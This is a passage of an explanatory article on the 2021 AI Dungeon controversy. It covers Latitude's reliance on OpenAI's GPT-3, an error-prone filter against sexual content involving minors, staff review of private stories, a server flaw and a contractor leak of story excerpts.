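# The 2021 AI Dungeon content filter controversy

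## AI Dungeon and its reliance on OpenAI before April 2021

AI Dungeon, made by the Utah startup Latitude, is an online text game in which a player and a computer program take turns writing a story. In April 2021, under pressure from OpenAI, whose software generated the game's text, Latitude turned on a filter meant to block sexual content involving minors. The filter also blocked innocent stories, and Latitude's staff read stories that players had kept private. Many players protested, and some left for rivals such as NovelAI.

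The protest combined three disputes: what fiction may contain, who may read it, and how well the filter worked. All three stem from Latitude's decisions over the previous eighteen months about which program would generate the stories and whose computers it would run on.

### How a story gets written

A player picks a setting, such as fantasy or mystery, or writes their own opening. The player then types actions or lines of narration, and the game adds a passage after each one. The passages come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that continues a given text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. Nick Walton, who created the game as a student at Brigham Young University, said in *Creating the ever-improvising text adventures of AI Dungeon 2* (Harris, 2020) that ordinary software turns the player's input into the second person and trims unfinished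 sentences from the end of the model's output.

*2019*, an essay in the series 50 Years of Text Games, includes a sample session that gives a fair idea of how the game is played. In the premise, written by a person, the player is a wizard who has travelled to a ruin to find a book of magic. The model continues the story by saying that fire has already destroyed the book. The player types an instruction to search for another, and the model supplies a small volume with an old leather cover, in a language that no human could understand. The player then writes a line of narration in which the wizard's mind begins to vibrate, and the model adds that the wizard feels weak and tired. Apparently dissatisfied, the player presses the button for a new version, in which the wizard feels stronger than ever. The wizard then tries to fly, falls straight down, and succeeds on the second attempt.

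The model wrote most of those words, but the player decided where the story went and could discard a passage, undo a turn or edit the model's sentences. A finished story therefore contained only text the player had written or left in. Publishers Weekly (2020) reported that Emily Bellavia, who composed a whole fantasy novel this way, credited it on the title page as "Directed by Emily Bellavia, written by 'Dragon'", Dragon being Latitude's name for its best model. Because the player and the model both shaped the text, a passage that broke a rule could be something the player had asked for, or something the model had produced and the player was about to delete.

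AI Dungeon also stored its stories only as text, whereas a conventional game keeps a record of its characters, places and objects. On each turn, it sent the model the recent part of the story and any facts the player had pinned. Walton, posting on Twitter as nickwalton00 (2020), put the limit at roughly the last 1,000 tokens, a token being a word or part of one. The game therefore had no separate record of a character's age, and any filter would have to rely on the wording of the text.

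### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

Walton built the first version at a hackathon in spring 2019, using a small edition of OpenAI's model GPT-2. It offered menus of actions, many of them gibberish, and a couple of thousand people tried it. OpenAI had at first held back the largest edition of GPT-2, citing fears that people would use it to produce misleading news and abusive posts, but published it in November 2019. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* included the code and the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights could run the model on their own machine, alter it, and keep using it even if OpenAI later objected to the use.

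Walton fine-tuned GPT-2, which means he trained the finished model further on a smaller set of texts to pull its output towards their style. The texts were interactive stories he had scraped from ChooseYourStory.com, a site where amateurs publish branching tales in which the reader picks what happens next. According to *Here Be Dragons*, the stories came to 30 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the 40 gigabytes of text on which OpenAI had trained GPT-2. This was enough to teach the model the style of a text adventure, but far too little to displace what it had already learned. Players soon found that the game could also produce interviews and imitate almost any other kind of writing on the web.

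Some of the ChooseYourStory writers were upset to find their work in a public code repository, 50 Years of Text Games recounts, and they later noticed names from their stories turning up in the game suspiciously often. (Players who looked into the texts in 2021 found that several of these recurring characters came from tales of rape and mass murder, according to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki.)

The new version came out in December 2019, with a free text box in place of the menus, and 100,000 people played it within a week. Each session began with a download of the entire five-gigabyte model, and these downloads cost the university laboratory hosting it $50,000 in three days. Walton took the game offline, and fans helped him set up a way for players to share the files with each other and run the game at home. He and his brother Alan then founded Latitude to run it as a business. By February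 2020 the game had passed a million players.

OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights, but it kept those of its next model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (learned numbers) against 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2. Customers used GPT-3 through an API, with their software sending text to OpenAI's machines over the internet and getting a continuation back. Latitude had early access. After several weeks of work with OpenAI, including a new round of fine-tuning on what AI Dungeon's *Dragon Model Upgrade* calls "AI Dungeon data", it launched the Dragon model for subscribers paying $10 a month in the summer of 2020. (50 Years of Text Games dates this to June, other accounts to July.) Players noticed the improvement in quality at once, and some had told Latitude during testing that they would pay to keep the new model.

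### What OpenAI could now ask for

In the post announcing its API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering it: the revenue would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. A company can restrict or end access to an API at any time, which it cannot do once it has published a model's weights.

The post, which OpenAI updated that September, also set out the terms. Only approved customers could use the model, and only for approved purposes. Every application had to pass a review before it went live, in which OpenAI asked how open-ended the product was and how its maker planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI would cut off applications that caused harm or had "insufficient guardrails to limit misuse by end users". The second condition made customers responsible for what their users did. OpenAI singled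 out open-ended products, where people can generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as especially prone to misuse, and AI Dungeon fit that description.

Latitude had few alternatives to OpenAI. GPT-3 was far too big for a player's own computer. Walton told AI Business' *AI in tabletop games* that the game now needed a "massive deep learning GPU cluster", meaning a large bank of specialised processors. Latitude also could not move GPT-3 to another host, because it did not hold the model's files. It could move its own infrastructure, and Walton has described switching to a cheaper cloud supplier in a testimonial for CoreWeave's *AI Dungeon*. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to the technology underneath GPT-3, and everyone else went through OpenAI. Latitude could in principle have gone back to GPT-2, but its paying subscribers would have got much worse stories.

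Signs of the dependence appeared early. In August 2020 Walton disclosed that when a player wrote a custom opening, GPT-2 produced the first passage and GPT-3 produced the rest. Latitude had set this up to stop people from using a cheap game subscription to get around OpenAI's controls on API access. He added that the company disabled certain tokens, partly to make the output safer. When a player, PurdSurv, started a Reddit thread about a drop in the quality of the writing, players there quoted patch notes in which Latitude blamed a change "on OpenAI's side". Latitude could only report the fault and wait for OpenAI to help fix it.

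The developer now had to pay OpenAI for every turn of every story, which deepened its dependence on the company. In *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued that this expense was the root of the game's troubles because it left the developer "beholden to APIs" and to whatever moderation came with them. He reported that, according to the developer, a very active player could run up scores of dollars in API charges in a month. At $10 for a subscription, the developer would lose heavily on its most devoted customers.

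Investors were willing to cover Latitude's losses for a while. In February 2021 the company announced $3.3 million in seed funding led by the San Francisco firm NFX, according to TechBuzz News' *AI Dungeon Maker Latitude Raises $3.3 Million to Create Endless Gaming*. Latitude told Game World Observer that the game had around 1.5 million monthly active users at that point. A few months later, OpenAI's website listed more than 20,000 players a day, which would be only about 600,000 a month even if nobody played on more than one day. One of the two figures was probably imprecise or out of date.

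OpenAI had leverage over Latitude but asked little of it at first. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI had built filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, and required most of its customers to use them, but not Latitude. Neither company gave Wired a reason. The reason may have been practical, since a profanity filter would have blocked ordinary scenes such as tavern brawls. OpenAI also had some interest in the game's success, because its marketing used AI Dungeon as an example of what the technology could do. The exemption was a favour from OpenAI, and Latitude's most popular product depended on it.

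### Sexual content and the first filters

The models had learned from billions of words of web text, including pornography, and some players discovered this within days of the December 2019 launch. For some of them, sexual content became the main reason to play. A long-time player told Wired that GPT-3 was noticeably more inventive with sexual themes than its predecessor, and that they used the game to write about such themes, partly in a dedicated writing group. The game's official forums added separate channels for adult material.

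Some players complained that the game produced sexual content they had not asked for, even after an innocent command such as mounting a dragon in order to travel. Walton acknowledged the problem on Reddit within days of the launch and promised filtering technology. More seriously, players warned from the first months that the game sometimes produced sexual content involving minors. Latitude's staff banned players when they learned that they had used the game for this purpose. The prohibition that caused an uproar in 2021 therefore already existed, but Latitude had lacked a systematic way to enforce it.

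AI Dungeon did have a safe mode, which removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. It was on by default, but players could turn it off. Because it checked only for listed words, it could miss passages that described the same things in other terms. Some players reported that the model wrote better erotica with safe mode on, because it used analogy and euphemism instead. In 2020, players also noticed Latitude testing a cruder filter, which replaced every occurrence of the word "rape" with "respect", but Latitude soon dropped it.

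A reporter for Utah Business tried the game with safe mode off. Her first story, about a princess rescuing her kingdom, quickly turned graphic, and she concluded that without the setting the game was "all porn all the time". That was an overstatement, since a later analysis of leaked stories found sexually explicit wording in 31 percent of them. Hers is only one person's experience, but it supports the players who said that the model produced sexual content without being prompted.

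She asked Walton about this in February 2021, two months before the filter. He said that the company had not expected so much sexual content and was still working out how to constrain the model. By her account, he also said that Latitude did not intend to police players' stories. He said the aim was to "give users the ability to avoid types of content they don't want", which implies a filter that players choose to turn on for their own comfort. Walton could not guarantee that filtering would remain optional under the terms on which OpenAI supplied the model, though nothing in the interview suggests that he expected a change.

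### Published and unpublished stories

By default, a story was visible in the game only to the player who wrote it. Players could also publish their work, which others could then find through a feature called Explore. By early 2021, Explore listed more than 70,000 public scenarios, and some of those were pornographic as well.

Few people on either side of the later dispute objected to Latitude setting rules for Explore, where it was in effect a publisher choosing what to show strangers. Rules for unpublished stories were more contentious. Players thought of these stories as something like a private notebook, and Latitude had encouraged players to regard them as their own. Walton told Publishers Weekly in 2020 that people could do anything they wanted with their stories, including selling them as books, and that nobody else could publish a story without its player's permission.

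Latitude could still access stories hidden from other players, because it saved each adventure to the player's account on its own systems. When the game used GPT-3, it also sent the most recent part of the story to OpenAI's servers on every turn. Players who had downloaded the GPT-2 version in December 2019 could run it on their own computers without sending any text to either company, but this was not possible with GPT-3.

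## The filter of April 2021 and the protest against it

By the spring of 2021 OpenAI was examining the story text that AI Dungeon sent it, and at the end of April Latitude switched on a filter. The two companies' accounts of what happened in between differ slightly.

### Who found the stories

According to Wired, as quoted in Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, a new monitoring system showed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual content involving minors, and OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, gives a similar account in *Moral hazard*, a 2025 opinion piece in DT Next. He does not name the customer, but he describes a prominent text-based role-playing game whose stories often turned sexual, sometimes led by the player and sometimes by the model.

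Latitude gave its account in about 2023, after it had moved most of its business to other suppliers. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, the company noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing stories of this kind and raised the matter with OpenAI. OpenAI then prohibited them in its content policy. Latitude says it agreed with the prohibition, but that OpenAI made it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked all sex and fantasy violence. The company wrote that "the risk of getting shut down was real."

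In both accounts, OpenAI set the requirement and gave Latitude little time to meet it. They disagree about who raised the matter first and where the material was. Latitude mentions published stories, which any player could have come across, whereas OpenAI monitored the text players sent to the model, most of which was supposed to be private. The sources also disagree about whether the rule was new. Latitude says OpenAI changed its policy, but Utah Business reported at the time that OpenAI had complained of violations of its existing terms.

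The evidence for OpenAI's discovery is stronger than the evidence for Latitude's claim to have gone first. Adler described the discovery after he had left OpenAI and while he was criticising it in print, so he had little reason to flatter the company. Only Latitude's own statement supports its claim, but the claim could still be true, since a conversation about a few published stories might well have prompted OpenAI to look at the rest.

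Latitude's description of its options is plausible too. Adopting OpenAI's filters would have ended its exemption from them, and some later evidence suggests that this might have disrupted a fantasy game. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) found in user tests of a different role-playing system that the filters on OpenAI's API significantly disrupted play for some people, particularly during combat. Those filters were in use four years later, but the basic problem of telling a sword fight from a threat was the same.

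### The test and the announcement

Latitude turned on its own filter as a test on 26 April without telling anyone. Players found out when the game responded to some of their sexual stories with the message "The AI doesn't know what to say", which could equally have meant a technical fault. They shared their experiences and speculated about censorship and privacy. According to Utah Business, they soon worked out that the message appeared in stories depicting minors or bestiality.

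The next day Latitude admitted in a blog post that it had given players no warning, which had caught even its community moderators off guard. It said the filter was aimed at sexual or suggestive content involving minors, imagery of child sexual abuse, the sexual exploitation of children, and fantasy writing that sexualised minors or characters who merely seemed to be minors. There was no exception for stories that depicted such things without encouraging them.

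That list banned imagery, although AI Dungeon produced only text in 2021. Latitude had probably borrowed the wording from the standard policies of sites that host pictures. The list did not include bestiality, so either the filter was catching more than Latitude had announced, or players had misread the pattern.

Latitude also promised to keep supporting "other NSFW [not safe for work] content, including consensual adult content, violence, and profanity", according to TechSpot. The company presented this as consistent with its founding principles, which according to Screen Rant included "promoting freedom of thought and expression", alongside zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors.

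The post failed to calm players and gave them a new grievance by confirming that staff would review flagged stories, including unpublished ones. Players filled the game's subreddit with hostile memes and gave the app low ratings in the app stores. The volunteers who ran an unofficial Discord server for the game had to close it temporarily so they could sleep. Walton conceded to Vice that week that the company was "not perfect", but three weeks later Utah Business found that Latitude had still done nothing to address the complaints.

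Some of that silence may not have been Latitude's choice. In AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident*, a later notice about a leak of story excerpts that May, the company says OpenAI had to approve all communications at the time. It is unclear whether this requirement already applied in April. Latitude has accepted the blame anyway, writing that it failed to tell players clearly what was going on and why.

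### Why the filter failed on fiction

In the best-known false positive, the filter flagged a player for typing "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop". It apparently treated "8-year-old" as a reference to a child, and may also have reacted to "turn on", which can have a sexual meaning. It also flagged another player's line of dialogue asking after a "British boy" in a green jacket.

Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reported two more cases from one player, Kagamirin02. In one, a ballerina had twisted an ankle, and the filter flagged the story just after the player used the word "fuck". In the other, the player played a mother, and the game would not let the model mention her children. It blocked a turn in which she hugged them goodbye and left for work. Walton told Vice that these flags were errors and that players would be able to report such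 mistakes.

Techdirt calls the filter a blocklist, a list of forbidden words or phrases, but Latitude's post referred to a "model" that flagged content, which suggests a program trained on examples. Latitude later called the filter simple and poorly executed. Either way, the errors look like those of a program that reacts to certain words appearing near each other and mostly ignores how they relate.

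Such a program works poorly on fiction. Characters swear when they are hurt, and family members touch each other. Stories give ages for whisky, horses and laptops as well as for people. A story may also mention a character's age once and not repeat it for fifty turns. A filter that checks only the latest passage will miss the age, while one that checks further back will have more innocent words to match by mistake.

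Even a much better filter would have annoyed many players, because prohibited passages were presumably a small share of the total. In a hypothetical case where one passage in 1,000 breaks the rule, a filter that catches 90 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent passages would, out of 10,000 passages, flag nine correctly and about 100 wrongly. More than 90 percent of its flags would be false positives. If the errors were independent of each other, a player who took 100 turns would have about a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one false positive.

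This may explain why observers disagreed about how bad the filter was. In an article revised that June, Screen Rant judged that it mostly worked and that false flags seemed to be the exception. That could be true across all the passages in the game even if players were right that most of the flags they saw were nonsense. Neither view rests on a measured error rate. Players' screenshots show that errors happened but not how often, because people post the absurd cases and not the turns that went through normally.

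The filter also let through passages that plainly broke the rule. Vice saw screenshots of some, and on 1 May one player complained on Twitter that the model was still producing sexual content involving minors. Players could describe a prohibited scene without using the obvious words, as they had already discovered with safe mode. A stricter filter would have caught some of these passages, but it would also have blocked more harmless ones about mothers and ballerinas.

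Latitude had used word lists before without provoking a similar reaction. *How to Do Things with Deep Learning Code* (2023), a study of the GPT-2 version's source code, describes a function that replaced listed profanities in the model's output with asterisks. Players could switch it off, and a mistake removed one word without interrupting the story. The April filter stopped the story, and a mistake could lead to a staff member reading it or the player losing their account.

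This difficulty has persisted even as models have become more capable. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people who use the chatbot service Character.AI, found that they were frustrated by filters that could not tell pretend violence from real violence. A 13-year-old who liked role-playing with mafia bosses wanted to be able to punch one before getting a warning message.

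### Bans for text the model wrote

The first version of the filter could ban players automatically. Latitude has since acknowledged that some of these bans were wrong. Some players were banned because the filter had flagged an innocent sentence, and others because of passages that did break the rule but that the model had written.

An anonymous commenter under the Techdirt study described how this could happen. The model would produce an offending passage, the player would continue the story, and the game would send that passage back to the model as part of the next request. The filter then treated the model's words as the player's. This account is unverified, but it fits the way the game worked. An automatic ban made no distinction between players who left such a passage in because they wanted it, players who had skimmed past it, and players who were writing the next line to steer the story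 elsewhere.

Players told Screen Rant that harmless scenes with child characters had become sexual without any prompting. Players also found unsafe material in the texts that Latitude had used for fine-tuning, and traced part of the problem to those texts. Latitude conceded that it should have screened the texts better. It removed the material players had found and trained a new model.

The model kept producing unwanted passages. According to AI Dungeon's help page, Latitude later found that OpenAI's base model, the starting point for fine-tuning, "also contained unsafe data". Latitude could clean its own fine-tuning texts, but not OpenAI's model. So OpenAI had demanded that Latitude stop a kind of text that OpenAI's own product tended to produce, and Latitude passed the penalty on to its players.

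*The Ethics of AI in Games* (2023) makes this objection in general terms. The policy put all the responsibility on players for text that Latitude's software had helped to create. The paper recommends that games state who is responsible for a model's output and give players tools to avoid content they do not want. The first recommendation is hard to apply when the player and the model both write parts of a story. But even without settling every case of shared authorship, Latitude could have seen that banning players for sentences they had not written was unfair, and it could have blocked the passage instead.

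### Arguments about the rule itself

Better engineering could in principle have fixed the bans and the false positives. A smaller group of players also objected to the rule itself, or at least to where they thought it would lead. On the first day, the player Wolfe#7442 wrote on Discord that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but it was hard to get invested in a product whose rules would keep expanding. Utah Business quotes the worry as "the creeping nature of such censorship".

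That prediction was right about OpenAI but wrong about Latitude. According to Adler, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models altogether after months of internal debate. By August 2021 Latitude was telling players that OpenAI's filter went beyond Latitude's own policies. People inside OpenAI had probably been concerned about more than sexual content involving minors from the start. GMX's *Former OpenAI product safety lead concerned about ChatGPT introducing erotic content* quotes Adler recalling that "an uncomfortable amount of this traffic" was turning into "all sorts of sexual fantasies". Latitude's own rule has stayed narrow, and in 2026 its *What triggers the AI filter?* still lists the sexual exploitation of children as the only intended trigger.

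The wider ban had a partly separate rationale. Adler says that OpenAI worried about erotica because some users became intensely attached to chatbots, which it feared could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI has since wavered on erotica. In 2025 Altman said that the company was not the "moral police" (Fortune, 2025) and announced erotica for verified adults. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the plan in March 2026. Because the reasons for the two bans differed, a ban on sexual content involving minors need not lead to a ban on all other sexual content.

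A player called CabbieCat, who had survived sexual assault as a child, used the game to work through it. CabbieCat told Vice that the game let a player enter a scene, pause it or edit it at will, and called this "an excellent therapeutic tool". Such a story might have to depict abuse to serve its purpose, and Latitude's definition of banned content covered such depictions. CabbieCat also doubted that Latitude had made the change to protect victims like them, and suspected the company wanted to shed its reputation for pornography.

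One person's testimony cannot establish that the game worked as therapy, and a model that might turn a scene sexual without warning is risky to use for that purpose. But the testimony does show that the rule had a drawback for someone it was supposed to serve. An exemption would have been difficult to run, because the same words could serve a survivor or someone seeking gratification, and Latitude could have told them apart only by asking about the player's life or reading more of their stories. A second player told Vice that he used the game to explore BDSM with his wife's feelings in mind. Latitude had promised to keep consensual adult content, so his complaint was about the broken filter and the people reading players' stories. A more accurate filter, with nobody reading the stories, would have resolved it.

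Critics of the filter also argued that invented text harms nobody. In a tweet that TechSpot reproduced, the player who complained on 1 May also asked how the filter would protect any real person. One Techdirt commenter went further and suggested, without evidence, that fabricated material might reduce demand for real material. Others might fear that such stories instead feed an interest in abuse. The claim also depends on every character being invented, but a player could give one the name of a child they knew.

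"Content moderation decisions are difficult in some cases, but not this one," Altman told Wired, adding that this was "not the future for AI that any of us want". He was stating what OpenAI would allow its technology to produce, without naming a victim or predicting a crime. Latitude's "zero tolerance" was the same kind of statement.

That is a weak reason to punish an author but a reasonable one to decline to be a co-author. GPT-3 wrote most of the sentences in these stories, whereas a word processor adds nothing to what its user types. OpenAI did not have to prove that a sentence would injure someone before refusing to supply it. The same reasoning counts against the bans, because if OpenAI was involved enough in the writing to refuse, it and Latitude also shared the blame when the model wrote something prohibited on its own.

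### Written fiction in US law

In its post, Latitude called the prohibited material "child sexual abuse material", a term that usually refers to photographs and video, and cited legal compliance as one reason for reviewing flagged stories. This made the rule sound like a legal duty, although for text it mostly was not one.

The federal definition of child pornography, in section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code, requires a "visual depiction". The Supreme Court explained in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that such images are treated separately because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them prolongs the harm. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Court struck down a ban on realistic images made without a real child, partly because producing them created no victim. Section 1466A, which Congress passed in 2003, covers obscene drawings and cartoons but is also limited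 to visual material.

Written fiction can still be illegal if it is obscene. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by the standards of the local community, describes sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. The Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973) that words alone can meet this test. Prosecutors seldom bring such cases over text, but in *United States v. Whorley* (2008) a federal appeals court upheld convictions that rested partly on text-only emails describing the sexual abuse of children. Keeping a story private is not a complete defence. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) protects the possession of obscene material at home, but the *Whorley* court declined to extend that protection to receiving it by computer.

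A jury might therefore have ruled that some of the stories OpenAI found were obscene. Latitude's rule covered much more, including merely suggestive passages and serious writing about abuse, which the *Miller* test would normally protect. Federal law also did not require Latitude to search for illegal material. Section 2258A requires online services to report apparent child pornography once they know of it, but expressly does not require them to monitor their users or search for it. It was OpenAI that required Latitude to screen its players' text and have staff read what the filter flagged.

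## Human review and leaks of private stories

In its April blog post, Latitude said it had staff read flagged stories to improve the filter, enforce its policies and comply with the law. It later explained the procedure on Discord, Vice reported. A staff member would start reading a flagged story and stop if the flag looked like a mistake. If the flag looked right, staff "may look at the user's other stories" for signs of prohibited use. A single flag could therefore lead staff to read all of a player's stories, including those the filter had not flagged.

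Walton told Vice that staff looked at stories only in the "very few cases" that broke the terms of service, when a developer would check that the automated system was right. This cannot be quite accurate, because staff could not know whether a story broke the terms until they read it. According to the explanation on Discord, staff might also open stories that the filter had flagged by mistake. How much they read depended on how often the filter flagged stories, and Walton gave no figure for that.

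In about 2023, Latitude gave another reason for the manual moderation, writing on the AI Dungeon help site that OpenAI had required it. That would fit OpenAI's terms, but Latitude is the only source for the claim. In May 2021, an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired about a different requirement, that Latitude must now use OpenAI's own filtering technology. Even if OpenAI required human review, it may not have asked Latitude's staff to go through a player's other stories.

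### The players' case for privacy

According to Utah Business, the review of private stories upset players most and led them to ask how Latitude stored their work and shared it within the company. Mimi, a player who claimed to have written more than a million words with the game, including poetry, Twilight Zone parodies and erotica, told Wired that players felt betrayed. She and other angry players accepted that Latitude should police what strangers could see, but objected to its staff reading work they had shown to nobody.

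That distinction is somewhat persuasive, because an unpublished story has no readers to protect. OpenAI also didn't need people to read stories in order to refuse to supply certain text, since a program can stop generating text automatically.

Latitude needed people to look for the filter's mistakes, and a player facing a ban was better off if a person checked the flag first. But to do this, a reviewer needed only the flagged passage, without the username, and perhaps earlier text from the same story in case it mentioned a character's age. A reviewer could see within seconds, for example, that "eight-year-old laptop" did not refer to a child. Reading the player's other stories did little to test the flag and mainly served to investigate the player.

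The anonymous player who used the game to explore BDSM told Vice that he had started with Replika, a chatbot, because he could be rude or emotional with it without feeling embarrassed afterwards. He had moved to AI Dungeon for much the same reason. He called the filter's guesses "a poor excuse to invade my privacy once", and the further reading an outrage. CabbieCat, the abuse survivor, compared the news to learning of "a hidden camera in the bedroom all along". Latitude had always been able to open players' stories, but players learned in April that it had a procedure for doing so.

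The possibility of human review also affected players who never broke the rule. They now had to think before they typed, in case an innocent sentence led staff to read their story. *The Ethics of AI in Games* adds that the abrupt change made an already opaque system harder to understand, which reduced players' trust in it. Latitude came to agree with the players and ended manual moderation in August 2021. According to Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?*, staff now read unpublished text only with the player's permission.

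### The security flaw

In the week the filter launched, players learned that outsiders could have read their stories too. A programmer called AetherDevSecOps, who had helped write the game's Discord bot, described the problem in *Leak in AI Dungeon made all stories publicly accessible* (2021). A flaw in the game's servers let anyone who knew of it read unpublished adventures, scenarios and posts in bulk. It put adventures going back to 16 December 2019 at risk. AetherDevSecOps estimated the total number of adventures at about 50 million.

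AetherDevSecOps found the flaw on 18 April, spent a few hours collecting stories as a demonstration, told Latitude on 19 April, and published the details about nine days later, once Latitude had fixed it. AetherDevSecOps had reported the same flaw before, but it came back after Latitude fixed it. This time, AetherDevSecOps decided that just reporting it had been a mistake and went public to gain "leverage" over the company. The published data contained only phrases that appeared in at least ten different adventures, and AetherDevSecOps claimed to have deleted the stories themselves.

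Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* gives different dates from AetherDevSecOps's account and leaves out the earlier discovery. Latitude writes that the researcher accessed its systems between 15 and 19 April. According to AetherDevSecOps, players created the stories on those dates, and the collection took place on the night of 18 April. AetherDevSecOps's version is more plausible, because the collection took 424,000 requests at roughly 1,000 a minute, or about seven hours. Latitude probably confused when the stories were created with when they were accessed.

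Latitude and AetherDevSecOps also disagree about why the details came out. Latitude says that it took too long to disclose the incident because it wanted to be thorough, and that the researcher went public as a result. AetherDevSecOps blamed the return of a flaw that Latitude had supposedly fixed. Latitude formally notified players almost six months after the incident, according to Gizmodo Australia. It said it had needed outside specialists to work out whose data the researcher had taken. The data included usernames alongside unpublished stories, but no passwords or email addresses. A username can identify someone who uses the same one elsewhere.

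Latitude says that, to its knowledge, nobody else exploited the flaw. That may be right, but AetherDevSecOps noted that Latitude had no alerts for unusual traffic, so it would have had to search its records to find earlier intruders.

To fix the flaw, Latitude switched off several features of the site, including voting, comments and the feedback form. Players therefore lost one way of complaining to the company in the same week that the filter began to misfire.

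### How many stories were sexual

AetherDevSecOps also used the collected stories to estimate how much of the game's content was sexual. The sample began with all 343,000 adventures created from 15 to 18 April, which contained 12 million actions (single entries by the player or the model). To keep only what players had typed themselves, AetherDevSecOps removed the model's passages, the opening prompts, multiplayer games, copies of other adventures, and any adventure beyond a player's fifth. That left 188,000 adventures and 3.9 million player actions.

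AetherDevSecOps then searched the players' text for words from two lists. The first held words with only a sexual meaning, and the 59,100 adventures (31.4 percent) that contained any of them were counted as explicit. The second held words that are unsuitable for work but can also have innocent meanings. Including adventures with these words brought the total to 87,300 (46.3 percent).

AetherDevSecOps called both figures lower bounds because the lists were incomplete. Leaving out the model's passages also lowered the count, since a story could turn explicit there even if the player typed nothing on either list.

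But the method could also overcount. A single listed word marked a whole adventure as unsuitable for work, and the average adventure had about 21 player actions in which such a word could appear. Suppose players writing innocent stories used a listed word in one action out of 100, perhaps as an insult. About 19 percent of innocent adventures of average length would then be marked this way. So neither figure is a lower bound, although the 31.4 percent is more reliable because the words behind it have fewer innocent uses. Vice's summary that roughly half of the game's content was porn went well beyond the data.

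AetherDevSecOps also confused the share of stories with the share of players in writing that "almost half of the userbase" was involved with such stories. Because no player contributed more than five adventures, the 87,300 marked ones came from at least 17,460 people. The share of players with a marked adventure could be as low as about 15 percent, if those 17,460 people wrote all the marked adventures and nothing else, and every other player in the sample wrote a single story. It could also be as high as 100 percent.

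Latitude declined to give Wired its own figures. For the privacy dispute, the exact share of explicit stories matters less than the number of people a leak could harm. Even if half of the stories marked explicit were marked wrongly, the sample would contain almost 30,000 explicit stories from four days. AetherDevSecOps compared stealing them to hacking an adult website, with the same opportunities for blackmail.

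### How much staff would have had to read

The sample also suggests how much work the filter could create. Twelve million actions in four days is about 3 million a day, and the actual daily total was higher because the sample left out play in adventures begun earlier. If the filter checked every action and wrongly flagged a hypothetical 0.1 percent of them, it would raise about 3,000 false flags a day.

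Vice reported that Latitude had a staff of 20. If they had all shared the work equally, each would have read 150 false flags a day, on top of the correct ones. At two minutes per flag, the false ones alone would have taken a combined 100 hours a day, a full day's work for twelve or thirteen people.

Latitude is unlikely to have assigned most of its staff to reviewing flagged stories, so either the filter raised far fewer flags than in the example or many flags went unread. If many went unread, Walton may have been right that staff looked at very few stories. But staff would then have missed most of the filter's mistakes, and catching those mistakes was the best reason for having people read the stories.

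### The Taskup leak

On 27 May 2021, Latitude learned that someone had posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan, an anonymous message board. According to a notice on the AI Dungeon help site, Latitude traced the excerpts to Taskup, a company that pays people to do tasks online. Latitude did not use Taskup or any other contractor for moderation, so it asked OpenAI about the excerpts.

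According to Latitude, OpenAI replied that its data-labelling company was using Taskup. Labelling means sorting examples by hand, usually so that a program can learn to tell them apart. One Taskup contractor was labelling text to help OpenAI identify sexual content involving minors. The text included excerpts from AI Dungeon, and the contractor posted some of them. OpenAI said it had stopped sending samples to the labelling company. OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the leak.

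Latitude says that OpenAI shared this material "without our knowledge or permission". Latitude had sent OpenAI the text, so its complaint is that OpenAI passed some of it on to others. While players were arguing over whether Latitude's employees should read their stories, at least one person unknown to Latitude was being paid to read excerpts. Walton's assurance about "very few cases" covered only his own staff.

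Players had little chance of finding out about such readers. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) describes an industry in which clients demand secrecy and workers often do not know whom they are working for. Taskup's website contained only a single line offering pay for tasks. Dzieza found that Taskup appeared to belong to Surge AI, a labelling company with OpenAI among its customers, but Surge's chief executive would neither confirm nor deny it. This reporting came two years after the leak and does not establish which company OpenAI was using in 2021.

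The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but this information never became public. Latitude says it asked players for no personal information except an email address, and it suspects that the player had typed real names and places into a story. Contract workers reviewing conversations with Meta's chatbots similarly came across users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses (Smith, 2025). Removing usernames before review would not protect players who had written their own names into a story.

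Latitude again delayed telling players about the leak. Latitude says its lawyers advised it to wait until it had reported the leak in every jurisdiction covered by the GDPR, the European data protection law, and that OpenAI took longer than Latitude would have liked to approve the announcement. Latitude now calls the delay a mistake and the legal advice unnecessary, and it no longer works with those lawyers.

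According to Latitude, the April flaw and the Taskup leak were separate incidents that people often mistake for one. Latitude could fix the flaw on its own servers, but no repair there would have stopped a contractor from copying excerpts that OpenAI's supplier had given them to read.

Latitude cites its response to a later breach as evidence that it has become more open. In August 2022 several people gained access to some of its stored files, including 54 minutes of requests that the game had sent to Davinci, a version of GPT-3, in December 2021. Latitude told players at once, and Walton answered their questions on Discord. Latitude's *Unauthorized Access of S3 Buckets on August 15, 2022* reports that the people involved apologised and confirmed that they had deleted the data. Latitude has since stopped storing such requests unless a player agrees.

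## NovelAI, Latitude's redesign and later rules for AI fiction

### How many players left

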